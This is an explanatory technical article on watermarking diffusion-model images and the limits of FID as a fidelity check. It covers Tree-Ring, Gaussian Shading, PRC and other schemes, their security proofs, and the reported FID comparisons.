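# Testing whether a watermark degrades a generative model's output, and the limits of FID as a fidelity check

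## How watermarks alter image generation and how FID scores a set of images

In generative AI, a watermark is a hidden signal in a model's output that a detector can find, usually with a secret key. Companies watermark images so they can later recognise them as machine-made and, in some schemes, trace them to the user who asked for them. Google has watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025).

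A watermark has to change the images in some way for a detector to pick it up. The developer needs to know whether that change makes the images worse, less varied, or different in some way that nobody thought to check. The usual evidence is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a number that compares one set of images with another. Knowing where the watermark is added helps explain what FID can reveal about it.

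### From seed to image

Many image generators are diffusion models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes two opposite processes behind them. The first gradually adds noise to real images until only noise remains. The second, which the model learns, turns noise back into images. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step, so coarse structure appears first and fine detail later.

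The starting noise is called the seed, or the initial latent. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion work on a compressed array rather than directly on pixels. In the experiments in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024), the seed is a 4 × 64 × 64 array of 16,384 numbers. Without a watermark, each number is drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that steer the denoising network, which removes noise from the array over 50 steps. A decoder then expands the result into a 512 × 512 pixel image. If the sampling method adds no further noise, the prompt and the seed together determine the image, so all the variety among images for one prompt comes from the seed.

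A program can also run this process roughly in reverse, compressing a finished image and retracing the denoising steps to estimate the seed behind it. This is called diffusion inversion. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) found that it works well enough even without the prompt, which someone checking a picture from the internet will rarely have.

### Marking a finished image, or marking the seed

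Post-hoc watermarking changes an image after the model has made it. *MarkDiffusion* (2025), a paper on an open-source watermarking toolkit, gives the example of DwtDct, which hides its signal in the image's frequency components and which the open-source Stable Diffusion model has used. SynthID-Image is also post-hoc and uses a neural network to add the signal. In both cases the developer has an original and a marked copy, and can measure how much the pixels changed or ask people to compare the two side by side.

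A watermark can also be built into generation. Some methods retrain part of the model, such as the decoder. Seed-based methods leave the model unchanged and alter only how the seed is drawn.

A seed-based watermark leaves no unmarked original to compare against. The developer can run the same prompt from a clean seed, but that produces a different picture, with a different dog in a different garden, so the pixel differences between the two don't measure the watermark's effect. The developer has to compare marked images as a group with clean images as a group. Gowal and colleagues consider this harder, since nobody can directly judge how much quality has changed for any one prompt. They also warn that watermarks of this kind may reduce diversity, which they call "incredibly difficult to test for". Diversity has to be judged across the whole set, because each image of a dog could be flawless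 even if all the dogs looked alike.

### Three seed-based watermarks

Wen and colleagues' **Tree-Ring** watermark alters the seed's Fourier transform, which rewrites an array of numbers as a sum of waves, from slow to rapid. They overwrite a disc of low-frequency entries with a fixed pattern, transform back, and generate the image as usual. They tried three patterns: all zeros, a single random Gaussian draw reused for every image, and concentric rings with a constant value along each ring. The rings are meant to make the watermark robust to rotation, because rotating an array also rotates its Fourier transform. The zeros depart furthest from Gaussian noise, and Wen and colleagues expected the random pattern to disturb generation least. With each pattern, the same disc appears in every seed's Fourier transform. The detector inverts the image to estimate its seed, takes the seed's Fourier transform,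 and measures how far the disc is from the fixed pattern.

*Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) encodes a message, such as a user's ID number, in the seed. It repeats the message until it fills the seed (a 256-bit message fits 64 times into 16,384 values), then encrypts the result with a secret key so that the bits look random. Each bit determines which part of the bell curve one seed value is drawn from. In the simplest version, 0 means the negative half and 1 the positive half, so the bits set the signs and the magnitudes are random. To read the message, the detector inverts the image, takes the signs, decrypts them and takes the most common value among the copies of each bit. If the key and the message don't change, the signs are the same in every image.

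**The PRC watermark.** Gunn and colleagues also set the signs and leave the magnitudes random, but they take the signs from a pseudorandom code (PRC). The secret key is essentially a long list of parity checks, each involving only a few positions. For example, one check might require the signs at positions 5, 812 and 9,003 to multiply to +1. For every image, the program draws a new random string of signs that satisfies most of the checks. Without the key, the signs look like coin tosses. A detector recovers the signs by inversion and uses the key to confirm that they satisfy more checks than coin tosses would.

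Under a fixed key, Gaussian Shading repeats its signs from one image to the next, so its proof covers only a single image. The proof for the PRC watermark covers many images because its signs do not repeat in this way. *Lossless Reversible Watermarking for AIGC with Applications in Authentication* (2026) lists recent variants in this family that rotate and rescale the seed, or that change the secret key from session to session.

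### Quality and fidelity

Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles*, argue that evaluations of these methods have confused quality with fidelity. Quality is how good the images are, as judged by people or by a score. Fidelity is how closely the watermarked model's output distribution matches the clean model's. In their view, the model provider is responsible for quality and the watermark designer for fidelity, because the designer did not build the generator and can promise only that the watermark leaves its behaviour unchanged.

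A watermark can affect image quality and fidelity differently. One that happened to avoid the seeds that produce malformed hands would raise quality but lower fidelity. A perfectly faithful watermark would still yield poor pictures if the model itself were poor.

To support their case, Gesny and Giboulot describe a company that holds one secret key, which it cannot change, and assigns each user a personal message that goes into every image made for that user. Under Gaussian Shading, each user's seeds then always have the same signs. Taken over all users, the seeds still cover the whole Gaussian, so the average looks fine even if one user's signs lead to worse images. Gesny and Giboulot describe such a user as having half of the seed space, which understates the restriction. Each value in the seed keeps half its range, but with all 16,384 signs fixed, the user has only one of 2^16,384 possible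 sign combinations.

They propose measuring fidelity at the seed, before any image exists, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. They compute it between the standard Gaussian and the distribution of seeds under one key and one encoded message. This approach is attractive because the generator treats every seed by the same rules, so if the two seed distributions match, the image distributions match too, whatever the model.

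A mismatch is harder to interpret. Gesny and Giboulot credit Tree-Ring with showing that a large distortion of the seed need not produce bad images, so a loss at the seed may overstate what anybody would see. The divergence is also infinite for any scheme that rules out some seeds, including their own, so they use an approximation that holds for very long seeds. A developer who wants to know how the images changed still has to examine a great many of them, and FID is used for this.

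### How FID works

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, a paper mostly about training generative adversarial networks, an older family of image generators. They wanted to improve on the Inception Score, which rates generated images without comparing them with real ones.

Heusel and colleagues start from the fact that two distributions are equal if every function in a sufficiently rich family has the same average under both. Nobody can check every function in such a family, so they kept only the mean and covariance, "for practical reasons". This is why a FID of zero does not prove that two distributions are equal. They computed the mean and covariance on features extracted by a vision network, since raw pixels are a poor guide to what a picture shows.

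FID compares the images being scored with a reference set, which may consist of real photographs or unwatermarked generations. Every image in both sets is run through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The network's last pooling layer, just before the classification layer, outputs 2,048 numbers for each image. FID treats these numbers as coordinates, so each image becomes a point in 2,048-dimensional space and each set becomes a cloud of points.

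FID then summarises each cloud by its mean and covariance. The mean is a list of 2,048 averages that gives the cloud's centre. The covariance is a 2,048 × 2,048 table that describes the cloud's width and shape by recording how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. Because the table is symmetric, it holds about 2.1 million distinct numbers. All of them have to be estimated from the images, which is one reason FID is less reliable for small sets.

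Finally, treat both clouds as if they were Gaussian and compute the squared Fréchet distance between them. With means m₁ and m₂ and covariances A and B, the formula is

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(A + B − 2(A^(1/2) B A^(1/2))^(1/2))

The first term is the squared distance between the two centres. In the second term, Tr means the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power 1/2 means a matrix square root, which gives the original matrix when multiplied by itself. Heusel and colleagues write the last part as (AB)^(1/2), which has the same trace.

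With a single feature instead of 2,048, the formula becomes easy to read. The covariances shrink to ordinary variances, s₁² and s₂², and the second term becomes s₁² + s₂² − 2s₁s₂. So

FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

Suppose the feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in the clean images, and mean 5.3 and standard deviation 1.6 in the watermarked ones. The shift in the mean contributes 0.3² = 0.09 and the narrower spread contributes 0.4² = 0.16, so the FID is 0.25. A watermark that makes images more alike can therefore raise FID even if the average image doesn't change, as long as the features capture the similarity.

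FID needs the full matrix formula because the correlations between features can also differ between two sets of images. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and the same mean in both sets, but are uncorrelated in the first set and have a correlation of 0.6 in the second. The one-dimensional formula gives zero for each feature, while the matrix formula gives about 0.21.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of celebrity faces by increasing amounts. They added noise, blurred the pictures, covered parts of them with black rectangles, twisted them into swirls, flipped pixels to black or white, and replaced some of the faces with ImageNet pictures. FID rose with the amount of damage every time, while the Inception Score sometimes fluctuated or stayed flat. This is good evidence that FID tracks severe damage. But even the mildest noise made up a quarter of each picture,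 and a watermark fit for deployment changes images far less. The samples were also large, with 50,000 damaged images compared against the whole collection.

A lower FID is better, and the paper's examples of generated faces range from an FID of 500 down to 3. The FIDs of a watermarked and a clean model usually differ by a few points or less.

What FID measures depends on the reference set. If the reference images are real photographs, FID measures only the part of quality that resemblance to photographs captures. It comes closer to measuring fidelity when the reference images are unwatermarked images from the same model, because the watermarked images are then compared with the model's own normal output.

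### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

Computing FID twice on fresh images from the same model gives two slightly different scores, because each run draws new seeds. We should therefore expect some gap between a watermarked and a clean model even if the watermark has no effect. Researchers often use a significance test to decide whether a gap is larger than chance would produce.

A simpler case than FID shows how such a test works. A coin toss decides whether each of 20 images is watermarked, and a rater then says which ones are. The null hypothesis is the claim under test, usually that there is no effect. In this case, it is that the rater can only guess and is right half the time. Suppose the rater gets 15 right. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the test are true. A guesser would get 15 or more right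 about 2 percent of the time, so p is about 0.02. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is at or below a cut-off they set beforehand, most often 0.05.

A faintly visible watermark might let the rater answer correctly 60 percent of the time in the long run. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of that size when it exists. With 20 images, the rater needs at least 15 correct answers to reach significance, so the power is only about 13 percent. With 200 images, it rises to about 86 percent.

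A non-significant result can be very weak evidence that a watermark is invisible. If the rater gets 12 of 20 right, p is about 0.25, but 12 of 20 is also exactly the 60 percent that a faintly visible watermark would give. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list treating a large p-value as proof of no effect among the common misreadings of p-values. A large p-value shows only that the data would not be unusual if the null hypothesis were true, and they would not be unusual under many other hypotheses either.

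Watermarking papers also use p-values for detection, which is easy to confuse with their use in testing for degradation. A detector can report how likely an unmarked image would be to match the key as well as the tested image does, and Wen and colleagues built such a test for Tree-Ring. The developer hopes for a small p-value in detection, because it means the detector has found the watermark, but a large one in a test for degradation. Testing too few images can easily produce a large p-value.

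## Proofs that a watermark leaves the output distribution unchanged

If a developer can prove that the watermarked model has the same output distribution as the clean one, the watermark cannot lower any quality score, including scores not yet invented. This conclusion does not depend on how many images anyone has tested. However, papers use words like "lossless" for guarantees of very different strength. Some guarantees cover a single image made with an unknown key. Others cover any number of images made with the same key, which is how a company would normally use a watermark.

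### One image, averaged over keys

The weakest of these guarantees is distortion-freeness, which Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, define as an average over keys. For a given prompt, let P(x) be the probability that the clean model produces image x, and let P_k(x) be the probability that the watermarked model produces it with key k. The watermark is distortion-free if

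E_k[P_k(x)] = P(x) for every image x

where E_k is the average over random keys. Someone who sees one image and does not know the key therefore faces exactly the clean distribution.

Yossef and colleagues' own watermark generates several candidate images for each request, scores them with a secret keyed function, and returns one. Averaged over keys, every candidate is equally likely to be returned. Under any one key, images with certain content score higher and are returned more often, and the detector tests for this bias. Yossef and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed key need not preserve the clean distribution.

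A distortion-free watermark can still eliminate variety in a model's output. Gunn and colleagues point out that a model would satisfy the definition even if it fixed its randomness and so had only one response to each prompt. For example, if the key is the random seed, a user who asks for a dog gets the same image every time, even though the images across all possible keys follow the unwatermarked model's distribution.

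### Two seeds under one key

Gaussian Shading is a less extreme example that is easy to work through. Suppose a fixed key sets the signs of all 16,384 seed values and leaves their magnitudes random. Each value is then Zᵢ = sᵢ|Yᵢ|, where sᵢ is the sign and Yᵢ is a fresh draw from the standard Gaussian. To anyone without the key, sᵢ is a fair coin toss, so a single seed looks like ordinary Gaussian noise.

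Now take a second seed, Z′ᵢ = sᵢ|Y′ᵢ|, made with the same key. The signs cancel when the two are multiplied, which leaves

E[ZᵢZ′ᵢ] = E|Yᵢ| × E|Y′ᵢ| = √(2/π) × √(2/π) = 2/π ≈ 0.64

For two clean seeds, the expected product is 0, and the sum of all 16,384 products is usually within a few hundred of zero, since its standard deviation is 128. Under the fixed key, the expected sum is about 10,430. Two images are therefore enough to expose the watermark if inversion recovers their seeds reasonably well. The repetition can also be visible. When Gunn and colleagues asked for a rose breaking through a cube of ice, Gaussian Shading put the flower in the same place every time.

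Such a key confines the seed to one orthant, the region where every coordinate has a given sign, which Gunn and colleagues call a "quadrant". Yang and colleagues' sampling rule confirms this, so the "half" that Gesny and Giboulot mention applies only to individual coordinates.

All users together do not cover the whole space if the same stream of key bits encrypts every user's 256-bit message. The scheme can then produce at most 2^256 of the 2^16,384 sign patterns, however many users there are.

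### Several images, and why exact preservation fails

A stronger guarantee would cover q images made with the same key:

E_k[P_k(x₁) × … × P_k(x_q)] = P(x₁) × … × P(x_q)

A whole batch of watermarked images would have the same joint distribution as a batch of clean ones. This requirement rules out the repeated dog and the repeated signs, but it also rules out the watermark itself if the program draws each image independently once the key is fixed.

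To see why, let A be any set of images, such as those with the dog on the left. The probability that two watermarked images both fall in A is

E_k[P_k(A)²] = P(A)² + Var_k[P_k(A)]

This equals the clean value, P(A)², only if the variance is zero, meaning that every key gives A the same probability as the clean model does. Since A could be any set, every key would have to produce exactly the clean distribution, and then even a detector with the key could not detect the watermark.

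A watermark designer can get around this by using new secret randomness for every image and recording it for the detector. Alternatively, the designer can require only that the difference be invisible to observers with limited computing power and no key, which is the idea behind undetectability.

### Undetectability

Gunn and colleagues use a definition that Christ, Gunn and Zamir first proposed for language models. Let A now be any efficient program, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the seed length n. It can request images, look at them, choose further prompts in response, and finally output 1 if it thinks the images carry a watermark. The watermark is undetectable if, for every such program and every c > 0,

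|Pr_k[A outputs 1 with the watermarked model] − Pr[A outputs 1 with the clean model]| ≤ O(n^−c)

The program's chance of answering "watermarked" is almost the same whether or not the watermark is there, and the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

Undetectability also averages over keys, but this is harmless because the program can examine many images made with the same key. Suppose that one key in ten noticeably raised the proportion of dogs on the left. A program could request several thousand images of dogs, count how many were on the left, and detect the watermark whenever one of those keys was in use. Undetectability rules this out, so for nearly every fixed key, no efficient test could detect a change in the output.

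Post-hoc watermarks cannot meet the definition without extra assumptions because, as Gunn and colleagues note, anyone can distinguish a particular image from a modified copy of it.

### Repairing the proof for Gaussian Shading

Yang and colleagues prove their result by contradiction. Suppose an efficient test could tell a watermarked image from a clean one. Sampling the seed, denoising it and decoding it are also efficient, so anyone could run these steps on a string of bits and apply the test to the resulting image to distinguish encrypted bits from random ones. That would break ChaCha20, the cipher that Gaussian Shading uses, and cryptographers know of no practical way to do so. The argument is valid, but it only considers a test that receives a single image.

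In *Towards a Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Thietke, Müller and colleagues (2025) criticise the proof for this and for an unclear security definition. They also found that Yang and colleagues had not specified how a provider should manage its keys. ChaCha20 turns a secret key and a nonce, a number meant to be used once, into a long keystream that it combines with the message. The same key and nonce always give the same keystream, so whether Gaussian Shading repeats its signs depends on the nonce as well as the key.

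Their repair uses a standard cryptographic game called IND$-CPA. The provider draws a secret key. An adversary submits up to q message-nonce pairs and receives a watermarked image for each. It then submits one more pair, receives either a watermarked image or a clean one with equal probability, and guesses which it received. The watermark is secure if no efficient adversary can guess correctly with probability noticeably above one half.

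Thietke and colleagues show that Gaussian Shading passes if the adversary never repeats a nonce, assuming ChaCha20 is secure. The original proof corresponds to q = 0. One step in the new proof is loosely written, because it assumes that an adversary shown a clean image is right half the time, which is false for one that always answers "watermarked". But that adversary is right about every marked image and wrong about every clean one, so it still wins only half its games and the conclusion holds.

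If nonces can repeat, the adversary wins almost every time. It requests an image for some message and nonce, submits the same pair again as its final choice, inverts both images, and compares the signs. A close match means the second image is watermarked.

The repair increases the storage and detection work Gaussian Shading requires. The provider can keep one key but must draw and store a new nonce for every image, and the detector must try all the stored nonces on any image of unknown origin. Each attempt adds another chance of a false match. Hiding the nonce in the image doesn't help, because it would need redundancy to survive compression and editing, and the repeated bits would reveal the watermark. Yang and colleagues' public code draws both a new key and a new nonce for each image, though the new keys add no security and increase storage. Gunn and colleagues' comparison reused both,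 and this difference helps explain the conflicting FID results for the method.

### The PRC theorem

In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) wanted to avoid this trade-off between variety and the work of detection. A provider could store a list of seeds and choose one at random for each output, but a longer list means more work for the detector, and anyone who requests enough outputs will notice repeats. With a pseudorandom code, the provider can draw a new string every time, and all the strings share a hidden structure that the detector can find with a single key.

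In the version that Gunn and colleagues use for images, the key contains a secret binary matrix G, a set of sparse parity checks that fit it, and a fixed secret string called a pad. For each image, the program draws new random bits and joins them to the message and some fixed test bits to form y. It then computes

c = Gy ⊕ e ⊕ pad

where ⊕ adds bits without carrying and e is a random string, mostly zeros, that flips a few bits of the result. The bits of c become the signs of the seed. Without e, an observer who collected enough of these strings could expose their structure by Gaussian elimination, the ordinary method for solving linear equations. The random flips prevent this, but leave most of the parity checks satisfied, so the detector still works.

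The theorem is that the image watermark is undetectable if the code is pseudorandom. Its proof resembles the one for Gaussian Shading. Anyone can take a string of signs, attach random Gaussian magnitudes, and run the image generator. If an efficient test could distinguish the resulting images from clean ones, then these steps followed by the test could distinguish the code's strings from coin tosses. The main difference is that this theorem covers any polynomial number of images, because the definition of a pseudorandom code already lets the observer see that many strings.

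The watermark therefore preserves every metric that a computer can calculate efficiently, even one that compares images with each other. For example, a program could request 10,000 images, compute their FID against a fixed reference set, and output 1 if the FID exceeds 20. This program is an efficient test, so if the watermark noticeably changed the probability of exceeding 20, the program would distinguish watermarked images from unwatermarked ones, contradicting the theorem. The same is true of any other threshold, so the whole distribution of FID scores stays practically the same.

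Christ and Gunn chose the demanding standard of undetectability because people use generated content for so many purposes that nobody can measure its quality for all of them. A benchmark can show that a watermark does no harm on the task the benchmark measures. Undetectability also covers tasks that have no benchmark yet, as long as an efficient program could in principle score them.

### The assumption behind it

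The theorem is conditional, because nobody has proved that pseudorandom codes exist. The construction relies on a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN), which involves a secret string of n bits. Each sample consists of a random n-bit string, which selects some of the secret bits, and one more bit that records whether the selected bits contain an odd or even number of ones. That last bit is flipped with some fixed probability. The construction assumes that no efficient program can distinguish these samples from purely random bits. Without the flips, Gaussian elimination would quickly recover the secret from little more than n samples.

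Christ and Gunn need one of two versions of this assumption. Either LPN must be hard for attackers who have time 2^O(√n), or both LPN and a related problem, planted XOR, must be hard for attackers limited to polynomial time. Planted XOR is the problem of deciding whether a collection of random-looking bit strings contains a small hidden group that sums to zero. The image watermark relies on the first version.

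Papers from 2026 still treat LPN as hard. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) cites an algorithm from 2003 that distinguishes LPN samples from random ones using 2^O(n/log n) equations. For large n this is far more than 2^√n, so the algorithm does not contradict the assumption. The paper's new algorithm is for refutation, which means certifying that a random system has no good solution. In *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) derive the hardness of a low-noise form of LPN from assumptions about the hardest instances of two coding problems, which would give more reason to believe that form is hard. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) still cites LPN as the basis for pseudorandom codes.

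Some recent attacks concern other things. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) describes how to break a different kind of pseudorandom code, built from local pseudorandom functions, by collecting about n² samples and examining pairs of positions. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) attacks the family that includes the image watermark's code, using perturbations that exploit its error structure. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the cryptographic results Anthropic's AI found, published on 30 November 2026, concern lattice-based encryption.

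### Practical settings outside the proof

There is a larger gap between the theorem and the software, which Gunn and colleagues say does not keep to the parameter limits that the proof requires. The important parameter is t, the number of positions in each parity check. A larger t hides the checks better but makes the watermark easier to destroy by editing the image.

An attacker can search for the checks by brute force in about n^(t−1) steps, counting each request for an image as one step. The seed has n = 2^14 values and most of the experiments used t = 3, which gives about 2^28 (270 million) steps, well within reach of a determined attacker. Gunn and colleagues recommend t = 7 for cryptographic security, which raises this to about 2^84. The detector still works on unedited images at t = 7, but they preferred t = 3 because the watermark then survives more editing. They advise against using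 the current scheme where secrecy is critical, such as for hiding messages in innocent-looking pictures.

The watermark does not necessarily lower quality at t = 3. The brute-force attack searches for one specific pattern among a vast number of possibilities, and an FID program does not run such a search. But a developer who uses these settings can no longer cite the theorem as proof that FID is unchanged. Gunn and colleagues therefore measured quality and trained classifiers to look for the watermark.

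### Matching a few moments

In *Spherical Watermark*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both the storage that Gaussian Shading needs and the heavy decoding of the PRC watermark. They use no encryption. In their default setting, the program fills the 16,384 positions with 31 copies of a 512-bit message and 512 new random padding bits. It combines each copy of a message bit with one padding bit, turns the results into plus and minus signs, and applies a secret rotation. It then scales the resulting vector to a random length, drawn from the distribution of lengths that Gaussian noise would have.

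The paper defines losslessness as indistinguishability to any efficient test, but proves a weaker property. If the message bits are random, any three of the combined bits are independent. The paper uses this to show that the seed matches Gaussian noise in its moments up to third order, which are the averages of single values and of products of two or three values.

Before the rotation, the match breaks down at the fourth moment. Let m be a message bit, and let r₁ and r₂ be the padding bits combined with two of its copies. The array then contains m ⊕ r₁, m ⊕ r₂, r₁ and r₂. These four bits always sum to zero modulo 2, so the product of their signs is always +1, whereas the product of four independent signs would average 0. The secret rotation makes this pattern harder to find, but matching three moments does not prove that finding it is hard.

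If a user's message m never changes, the pattern is simpler, because m ⊕ r₁ and r₁ either always agree or always disagree, so independence fails even for pairs of bits. The method still passes the two-seed check that Gaussian Shading fails, because new padding makes the expected product of two seeds zero. Hu and colleagues also report that their seeds were statistically indistinguishable from Gaussian noise in experiments, which is useful evidence but covers only the tests they ran.

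### How much a detectable watermark has to change

Instead of asking whether a test can find a difference, one can measure its size, as Gesny and Giboulot do with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL. Let Q be the distribution of seeds for a fixed key and codeword, the string of bits that the seed carries, and let N be the standard Gaussian. The fidelity loss is at most ζ when

D_KL(N ‖ Q) ≤ ζ

For Gaussian Shading, D_KL(N ‖ Q) is infinite, but D_KL(Q ‖ N) is about 11,400, because fixing the sign of every seed value adds ln 2 per value.

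Gesny and Giboulot's own scheme mixes the values with a secret rotation. They get a finite loss for it by treating the mixed values as Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². The loss per codeword bit is then ½[(1 + μ²)/σ² + ln σ² − 1]. In the setting that only fixes signs, μ² is 2/π and σ² is 1 − 2/π, so the loss is about 1.25 per bit.

Fixing the codeword makes sense for Gaussian Shading with a repeated nonce, because a user gets the same codeword each time. It doesn't describe the PRC watermark well, because that scheme draws a new codeword for every image, even if the message stays the same. A given PRC codeword also confines the seed to one orthant, but a user's images don't all come from that orthant.

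He, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Watermark Generation under Type I and Type II Errors*, show that some loss is unavoidable for any watermark that a detector can find. Let F be the clean distribution and G the watermarked one. Suppose the detector wrongly flags clean images with probability at most α and misses watermarked images with probability at most β, where α + β ≤ 1. Then

total variation distance between F and G ≥ 1 − α − β

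D_KL(G ‖ F) ≥ (1 − β) ln[(1 − β)/α] + β ln[β/(1 − α)]

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that F and G assign to the same set of images. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If a detector has a 1 percent false-positive rate and misses 5 percent of watermarked images, the distance must be at least 0.94 and the divergence at least about 4.2.

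The proof treats the detector as reducing each image to one bit, "watermarked" or "clean". Processing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the distributions of full images must differ at least as much as the distributions of bits. He et al. also show that, for a given detector, some watermarked distribution attains the bound. In the example, the best watermarked distribution gives flagged images 95 times their original probability and all others about a twentieth of theirs. A provider could sample from it by generating images until one passes a suitable acceptance rule, which would take 95 attempts on average.

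A provider can keep the change smaller by accepting weaker detection. For a watermark that returns one of N independently generated candidates, Yossef and colleagues prove that the detection rate for a single image cannot exceed N times the false-positive rate. With 32 candidates and a 1 percent false-positive rate, the detector can catch at most 32 percent of single images. No key can make any kind of image more than 32 times as likely as it was without the watermark, which caps D_KL(G ‖ F) at ln 32, or about 3.5. Because the signal in a single image is weak, Yossef and colleagues combine evidence from several images.

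A distance of at least 0.94 is compatible with undetectability because the two results concern different observers. He and colleagues allow any detector, including one that holds the secret key, and compare the clean distribution with the distribution under that key. Undetectability limits only efficient tests without the key. The PRC watermark's detector is efficient but has the key, so it can separate two distributions that those tests cannot. An observer with unlimited computing power could also separate them by searching for the hidden checks.

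A watermark can be distortion-free and still satisfy the bound because distributions that are each far from the clean one can average out to it. For example, a Gaussian restricted to a single orthant is almost as far from the full Gaussian as a distribution can be, but picking an orthant uniformly at random and sampling within it gives exactly the full Gaussian. An FID program is efficient and has no key, so a truly undetectable watermark would leave its scores practically unchanged even though the divergence for the key in use was large.

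## FID differences and FID ratios between watermarked and clean models

Most developers cannot cite a theorem that covers their software exactly as they run it, so they rely on FID. They usually generate one set of images with the watermark and one without, compute the FID of each set against the same real photographs, and compare the two scores.

Papers on seed-based watermarks tend to run some version of Wen and colleagues' Tree-Ring experiment. They generated 5,000 images with Stable Diffusion 2 and scored them against MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. They did this five times with different random seeds and averaged the results. The FID was 25.29 for the clean model and 25.93 with the ring pattern, a rise of 0.64, or about 2.5 percent, which they described as negligible.

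The reported standard error for the ring pattern is 0.13, which is roughly how far an average of five runs tends to fall from the average of very many. No standard error is reported for the clean model. If the clean average is about equally uncertain, the standard error of the difference is √(0.13² + 0.13²), or 0.18, and the rise of 0.64 is about three and a half times that. So the ring pattern probably did raise FID. But FID has no natural threshold for deciding whether a rise of that size matters to anyone looking at the pictures, so that requires a separate judgement.

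The other two patterns make a real effect more plausible. The all-zeros pattern, which departs furthest from Gaussian noise, had the worst FID at 26.56, and the random pattern had the best of the three at 25.47, as Wen and colleagues expected. They also found that a larger disc made the watermark easier to detect but worsened image quality. An effect that grows with the size of the change is harder to attribute to chance than a single difference between two scores.

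On a second model the order changed. Wen and colleagues generated 10,000 images with a model trained on ImageNet, whose clean FID was 17.73. The zeros were again worst at 18.78, but the random pattern was almost as bad at 18.68, while the rings scored 17.68, slightly better than clean. The standard errors were 0.16 for the rings, 0.09 for the random pattern, and 0.02 or less for every other watermark. The first two may be larger because the random values in those patterns changed from run to run, and some values suit the model better than others. If so, a company that reuses one pattern could get an FID consistently above or below the reported average. For the rings, a standard error of 0.16 over five runs means that single runs typically differed from the average by about 0.36.

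### When a watermark scores better than no watermark

Wen and colleagues compared Tree-Ring with three post-hoc watermarks, and on Stable Diffusion all three had lower FIDs than the clean model. The largest improvement came from RivaGAN, a neural network that hides a signal in finished images, with an FID of 24.51, or 0.78 below the clean model's. RivaGAN was not designed to improve images, yet its improvement is larger than Tree-Ring's loss, so it is hard to accept one difference as a real effect and dismiss the other.

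The clean score may be part of the explanation. All six comparisons on Stable Diffusion depend on one clean score of 25.29, reported without a standard error. If the true clean average were 24.8, most of RivaGAN's gain would disappear and the ring pattern's loss would nearly double.

Alternatively, RivaGAN may really have moved the images closer to COCO photographs in the features that FID uses. Photographs contain sensor noise and compression artefacts that generated images may lack, and the watermark's faint disturbance could happen to resemble them. Wen and colleagues did not test this explanation. Even if it is right, people would not necessarily prefer the watermarked images.

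The gain did not carry over to other experiments. On the ImageNet model, RivaGAN raised FID from 17.73 to 18.70. Gunn and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 2.1, again with COCO photographs as the reference set, and FID rose from 76.40 to 77.74. Their scores are much higher because they used far fewer images. The same watermark can look helpful or harmful depending on the model and the experiment, so a developer should not treat a lower FID after watermarking as a benefit, only as a sign that something changed.

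### FID ratios for a watermarked flow-matching model

Some papers divide the two FID scores instead of subtracting them. Wang (2026), in *Dynamics-Level Watermarking of Flow Matching Models with Random Codes*, uses such ratios for a watermark built into the model itself. A flow-matching model, a close relative of a diffusion model, learns the velocity (direction and speed) at which to move a partly formed image at each time t, as noise at t = 0 turns into a picture at t = 1. Wang trains the model to add a small push along a secret direction, with strength proportional to sin(2πt). The owner can later query the model's velocities and look for the push.

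The push reverses halfway through, so it cancels over the whole run:

∫₀¹ sin(2πt) dt = 0

The model's velocity depends on the current state of the image. Once the early push has moved an image to one side, the model changes it differently from there, and the later push does not undo that difference. The final image would be unaffected if the rest of the velocity were the same everywhere. Wang claims only that the output distribution is preserved "in practice", and the evidence for this is FID.

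The experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs. Wang trained two kinds of network, an MLP, which is simple, and a UNet, which is more commonly used for images.

| Setting | Real images | Clean models | Watermarked models | Clean FID | Watermarked FID | FID ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP, 5,000 steps | 1,000 | 2 | 6 | 7.4 | 8.1 (average) | 1.10 |
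| MNIST, MLP, 10,000 steps | 1,000 | 2 | 6 | 7.3 | 6.9 (average) | 0.947 |
| MNIST, UNet | 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 7.1 | 6.8 to 7.5 | 0.955 to 1.059 |
| CIFAR-10, UNet | 10,000 | 1 | 3 | 24.3 | 23.5 to 25.1 | 0.966 to 1.032 |

Wang describes the ratios as "confirming that the watermark perturbation does not degrade sample quality", and attributes the improved scores to random variation in training and to noise in estimating FID from a finite number of images. This explanation is reasonable, but it weakens the conclusion. If noise can lower FID by 5 percent when the watermark has no effect, it can also hide a 5 percent increase caused by the watermark.

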